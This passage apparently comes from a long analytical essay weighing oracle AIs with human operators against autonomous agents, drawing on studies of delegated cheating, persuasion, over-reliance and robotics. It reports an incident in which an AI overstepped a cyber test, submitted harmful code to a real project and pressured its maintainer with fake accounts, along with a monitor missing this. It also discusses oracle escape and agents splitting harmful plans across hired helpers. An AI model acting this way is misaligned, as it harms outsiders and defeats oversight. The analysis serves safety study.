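The conditions must all hold for the same plan, so the chance of stopping it is the product of their chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kitchen equipment firm's finance director understands 60 percent of the harmful plans she receives, disapproves of 70 percent of those, and can block half of the plans she disapproves of. Her values then stop 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 percent, of the harmful plans. If nobody could overrule her, the figure would still be only 42 percent. To stop nine in ten on her own, she would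 need about 97 percent at every step.

### People and machines told to cheat

The clearest evidence about refusal comes from experiments in which the wrongdoing was obvious. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a well-known game in which cheating is easy and profitable. Participants see the results of ten die rolls and report each one, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, up to a total of 60 cents for reporting ten sixes. Cheating in this game predicts some dishonesty outside it, such as fare dodging.

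*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which 390 people wrote two sets of instructions for reporting die rolls on their behalf, one for a human agent and one for a machine. Another 975 people then played the human agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions. Both kinds of agent nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. When the instructions asked them to cheat as much as possible, the humans complied with 42 percent of the requests and the machine, GPT-4, complied with 93 percent.

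The researchers repeated the comparison with a game about tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their earnings, knowing that 35 percent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. Human agents complied with 26 percent of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 percent. In the die game, the researchers also gave machines the instructions meant for humans and humans the ones meant for machines, and the gap remained.

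The human agents were in much the same position as a finance director whose employer tells her to do something dishonest. They understood the request, and many gave up money to refuse it. With an oracle, the director can still refuse. If the AI refuses 7 percent of dishonest requests, the director refuses 58 percent, and they decide independently, both would comply with about 39 percent. GPT-4 acting as an autonomous agent would comply with 93 percent.

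These figures may not carry over to a real firm. The human agents risked only a few cents, while a director who refuses her employer may risk her salary. The AIs were also older models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more. Köbis and colleagues found that developers could reduce cheating by adding a warning, depending on its wording. After a general reminder about fairness, three of the four AIs still complied with most requests to cheat at dice. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked much better. Developers can therefore get an agent to refuse some of what a director would refuse, but they apparently have to anticipate each kind of wrongdoing, whereas a director can object to one that nobody foresaw.

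### Vague instructions

People may also behave worse when they can get a dishonest result without asking for it. In two earlier experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, Köbis and colleagues varied how people instructed a simple program. Some wrote down which number it should report for each roll, some chose example data for it to learn from, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A comparison group reported the rolls without the program.

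| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for the program | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

An owner who tells an autonomous agent to raise profits is doing something similar to turning the dial. He never has to mention false invoices, and may never learn that the agent sent any. If he gives the same instruction to a finance director with an oracle, someone has to type the false figures, knowing they are false. This is a reason to prefer the oracle even if the AI has no hidden aims, because it is somewhat harder for the people who would profit from wrongdoing to distance themselves from it.

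But nobody in the comparison group had an adviser telling them to report a six. An oracle could suggest the dishonest step and supply an excuse for it, and 95 percent honesty would then be too much to expect. The distance also seems to come more from vague instructions than from the machine. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and in the die game they didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The difference was small in the tax game, where they told machines to declare 83 percent of their income on average, and humans 85 percent. An owner can give his finance director equally vague instructions and leave her to work out the dishonest part.

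### Refusal and replacement

An operator's refusal does less to prevent harm if the owner can ask someone else. If each person independently has a 42 percent chance of agreeing to cheat, the chance that at least one of five agrees is 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 93 percent, which is the same as GPT-4's rate of agreement when asked once. In the tax game, asking three people would roughly match the machine's rate.

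The owner may not have to ask five people. In another study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A firm that hires finance directors for their results could likewise end up with one who doesn't refuse to commit fraud, without anyone having discussed it.

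Refusing can still do some good when a replacement is available. It delays the owner, and each person who refuses knows what the owner wanted and may tell the bank. The games had no equivalent of this, so they probably understate how much a refusal matters in a firm. A refusal would matter even more if the director could take her objection to the firm's board before anyone replaced her.

### The Mythos 5 incident

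An AI can also carry out a plan that it disapproves of, or at least writes that it disapproves of when asked. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked several AIs to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had left internet access on and that the company's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of its 43 attempts, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

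In the worst case, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across all the AIs tested, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They started just before the AI submitted the code, using its summary of its work. They removed wording that wrongly suggested the people involved were simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation.

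With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. But even with all 16, it attacked in every one of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the AI behaves better with an operator, because it only answers her questions and takes no actions itself. She would also have had to open the fake accounts herself, which is hard to do without noticing that it is deceptive.

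However, an oracle asked how to get the protected data also has a difficult task, and it may recommend the attack for the same bad reasons. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be a character planted by the testers because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found concluded that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the AI's training may have favored conclusions that let it finish its task.

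The operator would therefore have to ask a separate question, such as whether the plan would harm anyone outside the test. Asking a fresh copy of the AI would probably help, since Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more often as it got further into the task. She would also have to supply the relevant facts, because Mythos 5's answers were usually wrong when it had few or none of the added facts.

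A developer could get part of this benefit without an operator by having software put the same question to a fresh copy of the AI before an agent acts. The fresh copy would need to see both the evidence and the agent's account of it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring programs would probably have missed the problem because the AI's reasoning made its actions look justified.

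Six of the seven AIs compared, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three AIs showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. In a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The newer Claude models also showed more awareness that somebody might be testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

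All of these tests were hacking challenges, in which breaking into something is the assignment, and none included a human operator. They show that an AI's answers can be better than its actions. We don't know how often a person would have asked the right question and followed the answer.

### Soldiers who refuse to fire

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, made a similar argument years earlier. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argued that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians and that a machine would have none. Like Davidson and his co-authors writing about coups, it also pointed out that a dictator's soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, but autonomous weapons would not. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised similar concerns in a 2013 report and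 called on countries to suspend the development of such weapons, though he acknowledged that machines would not kill out of revenge or panic.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built his reply on that last point. He argued that soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger or a desire to avenge dead friends. A machine has no such feelings and doesn't need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had positively identified its target. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. He thought machines might eventually do better, but didn't claim that they already could.

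The 1968 My Lai massacre provides evidence for both sides. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers, and most of those who disapproved did nothing to stop it. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air, landed between the soldiers and some of the survivors, and got those people out. A machine might never have joined in the killing, but under the same orders it might not have landed to help the villagers either.

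In the formula R = n × h × s × D, a soldier who refuses a criminal order lowers s, the chance that a harmful plan gets through, while a soldier who commits crimes of his own raises h, the share of plans that are harmful. Which effect is larger probably depends on who is in command. Arkin's argument is strong when the commander obeys the law, because the soldiers' own crimes are then the main danger. Under a dictator, the orders are the main danger, and it is better to have people who may refuse them. Similarly, a firm's finance director is most valuable as a check when the owner or the AI proposes something wrong.

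Arkin's argument also depends on machines following their rules under pressure. The Mythos 5 experiments give reason to doubt that they will, because that AI could state the limits of its task when asked and still broke them. Human Rights Watch's argument depends on soldiers being able to see whom they are about to kill, as Thompson saw the villagers. But if an oracle gives a gunner coordinates and describes them as an ammunition depot, he has no reason to refuse to fire, whatever is really there.

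### Persuading the operator

An operator who understands and dislikes a plan may still change her mind after talking to the oracle. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 19 AIs discussed politics with nearly 77,000 people. The AIs were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

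Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AIs and skilled people persuade others. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted the ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did. The AIs shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, against 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

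Much of the AIs' advantage came from writing a lot very quickly. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The kitchen firm could likewise make its oracle less persuasive by limiting it to short answers. But the director needs a full explanation to judge a complicated plan, so short answers would also make the oracle's plans harder to check.

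Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AIs changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and got signatures mainly from people who already did. A finance director who likes a profitable plan but has a slight doubt about it may therefore be easier to persuade to carry it out than one who finds it repugnant.

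Other results are more reassuring. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) lasted much longer than one conversation and also found little effect.

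The large effects on behavior involved paid participants, AIs instructed to persuade them, and an action that takes little effort or risk. Signing a petition takes a minute, whereas a director who signs a false statement to the bank could go to prison. None of these experiments tested whether an AI can persuade someone to do something she considers seriously wrong, as a misaligned oracle would sometimes have to do. But an operator talks to her oracle for years, and it can learn what persuades her.

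### Operators who stop judging

The operator's values won't stop a harmful plan if she has stopped consulting them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used an AI to classify the conversations without anyone reading them, and checked its ratings against human ratings on a separate set of conversations.

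The researchers looked for three problems. The user might come away from a conversation with false beliefs, let the AI decide what is right or wrong, or hand over decisions and actions that ought to express her own values. Severe cases of each were rare, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, at 0.076 percent. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the three problems to a moderate or severe degree, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

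Some users asked the AI for the exact words to send to a partner, sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next message. Some later regretted it and made comments like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations that users had acted against their own values, and in 0.048 percent that they had adopted false beliefs. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to tell the AI.

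An operator who had 500 conversations a year at the 0.018 percent rate would act against her own values about once in eleven years. But that rate is an average over everyone who used Claude that week, including people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Her rate could be higher because someone who routinely carries out an oracle's plans already leaves more decisions to the AI than most of those users do, or lower because her work may involve fewer personal questions. The study can't show which matters more, since it didn't follow individual people over time.

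Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe problem of users giving up their judgment got a higher share of favorable ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that developers could use to score answers during training, and it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer that left the user less in charge. Training on such ratings selects for approval, so an oracle could learn to take over an operator's moral decisions because she finds it pleasant, even if it has no plan to mislead her.

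Users often contributed when conversations led them toward false beliefs. The AI most often misled them by agreeing with what they already thought, and they commonly sought more of that agreement. A director who suspects that a supplier is cheating her may get confirmation from the oracle and then feel justified in cheating him back, because she is still following her conscience, in a way, but relying on a false account of the facts.

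### Harms that conscience catches and misses

An operator's values are most useful against harm that she can see, that affects people near her, and that most people would recognize as wrong. The table lists some plans an oracle might propose to the kitchen firm, with estimates of how an ordinary, decent finance director would react.

| Plan | Does she understand the harm? | Does she disapprove? | What probably happens |
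|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a rival's bid to push down a supplier's price | Yes | Yes | She refuses |
| Delay paying a small supplier whose owner she knows | Yes | Probably | She calls the owner first |
| Fit a thinner safety guard to save $2 per food slicer | Only if someone does the arithmetic | Not while it is just a saving | She approves it |
| Switch to a payment provider that gives the AI lasting access to the firm's money | No | She sees nothing to object to | She approves it |
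| Hide the firm's losses from its bank, when she wants to keep her job | Yes | Not enough to refuse | She goes along with it |

The food slicer is an example of statistical harm. Suppose the thinner guard raises the chance of a serious injury by one in 100,000 per slicer each year, and a million slicers are in use. About ten more people will be injured every year, but no particular customer is likely to be one of them, and the director sees only a saving of $2 million. She might well refuse if the plan listed ten people who would lose fingers. An honest oracle could help by calculating the ten injuries and putting them at the top of its answer, where she can hardly avoid judging them.

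A misaligned oracle could use the same knowledge to get around the operator. Armstrong's argument about approval implies that it would drop the forged bid, which she would refuse, and look for a plan whose harm was spread thinly or hidden in the terms of a contract.

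## How far human hands limit what can be done

An oracle can hide harmful terms in a contract only if someone lets it write the contract. If a finance director asked it only yes-or-no questions, it could not insert a hidden clause, however well it knew her. An operator can therefore limit the number and kinds of outcomes an AI can bring about, however quickly or conscientiously she works.

### How much an answer can carry

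A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and an answer of k bits picks out one of 2^k possibilities. If the operator acts on m such answers, the oracle can choose among at most

N = 2^(k × m)

courses of action. This holds even if she chooses each question in the light of earlier answers. Her questions then branch like a tree, and twenty yes-or-no answers still lead to only about a million endpoints.

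| What the operator acts on | Bits | Courses of action, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | about 1 million |
| Four choices from a list of 32 | 20 | about 1 million |
| A DNA sequence of 1,000 letters | 2,000 | a number with about 600 digits |
| One page of instructions | about 3,000 | a number with about 900 digits |

(The last row assumes 3,000 characters and one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English, where most letters are easy to guess from the ones before.)

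The number of available courses matters because a misaligned oracle can advance its own aim only if at least one of them would advance it. Suppose one course in a billion would. If the director wrote her questions without the AI's help, the chance that any of the million possible courses would serve the oracle's aim is about one in a thousand. With forty answers instead of twenty, about 1,100 courses would serve it, and the oracle would only have to steer her to one of them.

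The bound doesn't limit how much damage a single course of action can do. The question "Should we sell the warehouse?" takes one bit to answer, and a wrong answer can lose the firm its warehouse. The director is protected mainly because she decided what to ask. If she lets the oracle suggest the questions, it can choose what the million endpoints are, and the bound no longer helps her.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

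Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke based a safety design on this limit in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of permitted answers. They worried that a message could get its readers to release the oracle from confinement, so the designers must make sure that no answer on the list could do this. The designers could also estimate the length of the shortest message that might get the oracle released, and permit only shorter ones.

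One of their examples is a list of companies on a stock exchange, from which the oracle picks the one whose shares will do best over the next week. People act on the answer, wait a week and then score it. If there are L companies and the chosen one finishes in place r, the score is

(L − r) ÷ (L − 1)

The oracle picks one of 101 companies and can't write a persuasive essay about any of them. It scores 1 if its pick comes first, 0.5 if it comes 51st and 0 if it comes last.

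The oracle must also optimize only its score for the current answer. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but add up to something dangerous. A finance director who acts on 500 five-bit answers a year receives 2,500 bits, nearly a page of instructions. An oracle that optimizes only its current score has no incentive to use those bits for a single purpose.

Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and score the first half before running the second oracle. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, since both would gain if it worked. Armstrong and O'Rorke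 conclude that the best questions are ones that people can split into small parts and verify one at a time.

That rules out much of what people want from an oracle. Delivering one page of instructions 5 bits at a time would take 600 questions, and if the director needed a week to verify each answer, the whole page would take her more than eleven years. Yudkowsky's DNA sequence would also be too long to send this way. A laboratory could ask which of 32 molecules to test first, but a chemist would have to come up with the molecules.

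The design is flexible because people can score an answer by any standard they like, even one they can't put into words. To decide which research project deserves money, they could fund the oracle's choice and one picked at random, then score the oracle on how much better its choice turned out. However, they still have to supply the list of projects. The finance director wanted an oracle to give her new ideas, but this one could only help her choose among those she already had.

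### What another attempt costs

An autonomous agent has no comparable limit, since it can send thousands of commands and read the result of each. If the kitchen firm wants ten times as much work from its agent, it can run ten copies, which takes more computing power and perhaps more passwords. To get ten times as much from its oracle, it has to find, train and pay ten operators who read what they carry out.

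A recent hacking test gives an idea of how little another attempt by an agent now costs. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours.

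The conditions favored the AI. The testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the AI a head start. The result therefore can't show how often the public version would break into a real company's network, but it is better evidence of how much an attempt costs.

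At the median cost of $168, a thousand attempts by an autonomous agent would cost about $168,000, or somewhat more if a few expensive runs raise the average. With an oracle, a person would have to carry out every step. Even if she worked as fast as the AI, which is a generous assumption, each attempt would take her 15.4 hours and add $924 in wages at $60 an hour. A thousand attempts would take her more than eight years of full-time work. A wealthy criminal could afford the wages, but he would find it harder to recruit eight or nine skilled people who would spend a year breaking the law and never talk about it.

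Cheap attempts also make it worthwhile to try plans that will probably fail. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of working and each try is independent, five operators who try it once each have about a 5 percent chance of at least one success. Five hundred copies of an agent have a 99 percent chance, and at the same price they would cost about $84,000. But attempts by copies of one AI are seldom independent. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, and another five hundred copies would probably have failed too, because they would have lacked the same skills. Copying helps most when success depends on luck or on finding one careless company among thousands.

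Copying an agent raises the number of plans carried out (n), and it can also raise the damage from each bad plan (D), since one wrong instruction may reach every copy. The kitchen firm can cap how many copies it runs, as it can cap payments per hour, but it can't cap how many a criminal runs. It can also run the same AI against its own network before somebody else does.

### One oracle with many operators

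There is a limit to what one finance director can do, but the oracle she consults may have many other operators. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September. Most of them don't run a firm, but if one in a thousand asks in a given week how to improve a business's cash position, that is 1.2 million people. If the AI recommends paying suppliers after 90 days and one in a hundred follows the advice, 12,000 firms will start paying late, even though each operator has worked no faster than a person can and has carried out only one plan.

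People who decide separately protect each other partly by making different mistakes. For example, a small supplier with 40 customers might survive a few late payments but go bankrupt if ten customers pay late in the same month. If each customer independently has a 5 percent chance of paying late, two will do so in an average month, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 50,000. If all 40 instead follow the advice of the same oracle, and it recommends delaying payment in 5 percent of months, the average is still two late payments a month. But all 40 customers now pay late in the same months, so the supplier's chance of going bankrupt in any given month is one in 20.

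No operator in this example is more careless than before, and a study of any one of them would find the same rate of late payment. Real customers would follow the advice less uniformly, and the oracle would adapt it to each firm, so the true risk would lie between the two figures. But the supplier would go bankrupt if even a quarter of its customers paid late at the same time.

Agents built on one AI can fail together for the same reason. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of dividing work among several AIs. If all 40 customers used agents, their payments would be at least as closely linked, and nobody would read the advice before the money was held back. Wide use therefore doesn't make an oracle more dangerous than an equally widely used agent, but it can make a popular oracle more dangerous in total than one firm's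 agent, even if every operator is reasonably careful.

A bias can spread in the same way as a mistake. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a game in which players assign candidates from four invented ethnic groups to jobs and learn whether each hire succeeded. Although all candidates are equally likely to succeed, human players formed prejudices from early bad luck, such as avoiding Tufa doctors after one failed. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago found language models even more prone to this. A thousand managers who each had their own bad luck would form different prejudices, so a candidate rejected by one firm could try another. If all the managers took advice from an AI with one fixed prejudice, she would face it at every firm. The game doesn't establish that this would happen, because copies of an AI that receive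 different feedback may form different prejudices. They would share a prejudice if it came from their common training.

Wide use also worsens the problem of forecasts that change the outcome. If one investor buys the share an oracle says will rise, the price hardly moves, but if a million investors do, their purchases push it up. Armstrong and O'Rorke consider such questions the worst to ask a low-bandwidth oracle, because it can earn a high score by naming any company whose shares its readers will buy. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

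The other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to manipulate people but loses some accuracy. Software sometimes erases an answer before anybody reads it, and the oracle learns only from those occasions. In a small simulation, it forecast the profits of 26 companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when the public did, because it was predicting what would have happened if the forecast had stayed secret. The more people act on its forecasts, the less accurate they may be.

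If each of the 12,000 firms has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recognizing the advice as harmful, at least one almost certainly will, and a single public complaint could lead the developer to correct it for everyone. A private agent used by one firm lacks this advantage. But each firm sees only its own late payment, while the harm comes from all the late payments together, which only the supplier sees.

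### Whether agents still lack hands

A human operator can do physical work for an oracle, but this advantage over an autonomous agent matters less when the work needs no hands. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models. Agents still fail on most such projects, but they can complete a growing share of the work that people deliver as files.

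Agents are also gaining access to more equipment. Zhu and Cai cite a standard, previewed by Anthropic in August 2026, that would let an agent find and operate many kinds of programmable devices through a common software layer. Reviewing the evidence up to that month, they found a stronger case that agents had gained new means of acting than that they finish tasks reliably or recover from mistakes. They note that a weak AI can hold passwords that grant it extensive access, so access to a machine doesn't imply skill in using it.

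AI models are getting better at controlling robots quickly but unevenly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, and the next best model, Claude Fable 5.2, in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every episode that required only walking, and most models played a melody correctly on a toy piano in most episodes. None got a full load of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in the rack in total.

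Real robots are harder to control, since objects slip and distance estimates from cameras can be wrong. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a test by the robotics company XDOF in which AIs used a real two-armed robot for 16 tasks, with 30 tries at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, against 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

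These results are typical of the autumn of 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports the share of tasks on five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year and then to 43 percent in three months. Playground, which tests robots commercially, adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that AI agents will soon be able to use any robot connected to the internet, but notes that the models' slow thinking causes long delays between commands. At the kitchen firm, an agent might soon fit parts on an assembly line, but a person would still have to deal with a jammed machine.

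An agent that can't do a physical task can pay a person to do it. RentAHuman is an online marketplace where AI agents can hire people to inspect a shopfront, collect a package or photograph an event, and it holds the payment until the job is done. In February, Pereira (2026) described it in *RentAHuman.ai* as a reversal of the usual worry about automation. By December the company claimed more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. But creating a profile takes a few minutes, so the figure is a better measure of how many people would take such work than of how much work agents hand out.

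A hired person can carry out physical tasks for an agent but lacks most of what makes an operator a safeguard. The finance director sees the whole plan or can ask to, but somebody whom an agent pays $40 to collect a package sees only an address and a package, and the job looks the same whether the box holds spare blades or stolen goods. An agent could divide a harmful plan into twenty such errands, each innocent on its own, and hire a different person for each. Large plots are normally harder to carry out because they need many willing helpers, but this protection is weaker when the helpers don't know what they are helping with. They can still refuse an errand that looks suspicious, and hiring them leaves witnesses and payment records. Hired helpers also can't sign a contract for the firm or vouch for it at the bank, so the agent would have to persuade somebody like the finance director to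 do those things.

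## Whether people can tell that a plan is harmful

An oracle has to explain its plan in words its operator can follow, so a finance director who consults one can read the whole plan before anyone acts on it. People then carry out the plan where colleagues, suppliers and bank staff can see them. Someone who collects a package for an autonomous agent sees only that errand.

An autonomous agent may never write a complete plan. It can choose each payment after seeing the result of the last one, in which case nobody can read the plan in advance. The firm could require a written plan, but an agent can work from a line such as "improve supplier terms". A director acting on an oracle's advice would have to ask which suppliers and what terms, which brings out details that an agent can leave unstated.

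But those details describe what to do, and the harm may come from what happens afterward. AI safety researchers have invented several cases in which someone could read all of an accurate plan and still miss the harm.

### The fusion generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he posts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention this. Sooner or later other people work it out, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

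The AI in this story is honest and its operator means well. Wentworth blames the arrangement, which is safe only if the operator asks the right questions. He compares it to a table saw, whose dangers are obvious to nearly every adult. But powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to know the dangers of those problems. A designer can deal with a danger once, as with table saws that stop when the blade touches skin, while an operator responsible for safety has to get it right every time.

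Suppose the finance director overlooks a crucial question in one plan out of a thousand. With 500 plans a year, she has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in a year, and more than a 99 percent chance over ten years. One commenter replied that accident rates have been falling for centuries as people learn how accidents happen, and could keep falling toward zero. If the director's error rate halved every year, she would overlook about one crucial question in her career, compared with ten in twenty years at the original rate.

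That is a good answer for mistakes a firm can survive and learn from. It helps less with the generator, because nobody can recall a design that thousands of people have downloaded. Wentworth draws the same conclusion about proposals to limit AIs to reversible actions. An oracle's only action is to give people information, which can't be undone.

The director could end every conversation by asking what dangers she has failed to ask about. An honest oracle would then mention the bomb. Another commenter proposed that the AI itself check, and help only once it believed that the user wanted the result and understood its implications. This would probably prevent many accidents. But nearly everything can go wrong somehow, and a complete list of the dangers in a forty-page plan could run to four hundred pages. The oracle would have to know which dangers she cares about, and she would have to trust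 its selection.

A language model that imitates people might also leave out the danger for a reason Wentworth didn't have in mind. One commenter supposed that 99 percent of the people who invented such a generator would notice that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1 percent would miss the danger and publish. An AI that predicts how an article about the generator would continue would therefore imitate the people who published, and not mention the danger.

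Some readers thought the story was about misuse, since someone still has to build the bomb, and proposed restricting access to the AI. Others doubted that a design would be enough without the materials. Both points are fair, but the operator, who published the plans, didn't misuse anything. An autonomous agent with the same instructions might have published them too. But one commenter noted that an agent that had learned its user's values could infer that he wouldn't want cheap power if it put the world at risk. In that case the agent would be safer than an oracle that only answered his question.

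### The air conditioner

The man with the generator would have understood the answer if he had asked, but *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes people who wouldn't understand a plan they were shown. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would see the point of running river water over nearby surfaces. He wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution if he had no explanation and no chance to run it.

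A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, makes the same point with a tenth-century reader who has an exact blueprint for an air conditioner. He could study every pipe and still not expect cold air, because he doesn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor. He fails to foresee that the plan will work, but a reader could fail to foresee a plan's harm for the same reason. An oracle could teach him the physics first, but that might take years, and he would have to trust the lessons or repeat the experiments himself.

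How often modern readers are in this position depends on the subject. *Strong uncontainability* gives chemistry as a case where people have good reason for confidence, because they have measured its rules precisely and understand where the rules come from. They can be sure that no AI, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Human psychology is more complicated, and ways to exploit it have often surprised people. The finance director can therefore judge a new steel for the blades more reliably than a new advertising campaign, although the campaign is probably easier to read.

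The medieval reader's one good option was to build the machine and switch it on. He would have felt the cold within minutes. But a trial shows only the effects that appear during the trial. Running one air conditioner in one room could not have shown that the chlorofluorocarbons inside it could destroy the ozone layer. Chemists realized this in the 1970s, after manufacturers had been filling refrigerators and air conditioners with these gases for decades.

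### The diamond and the camera

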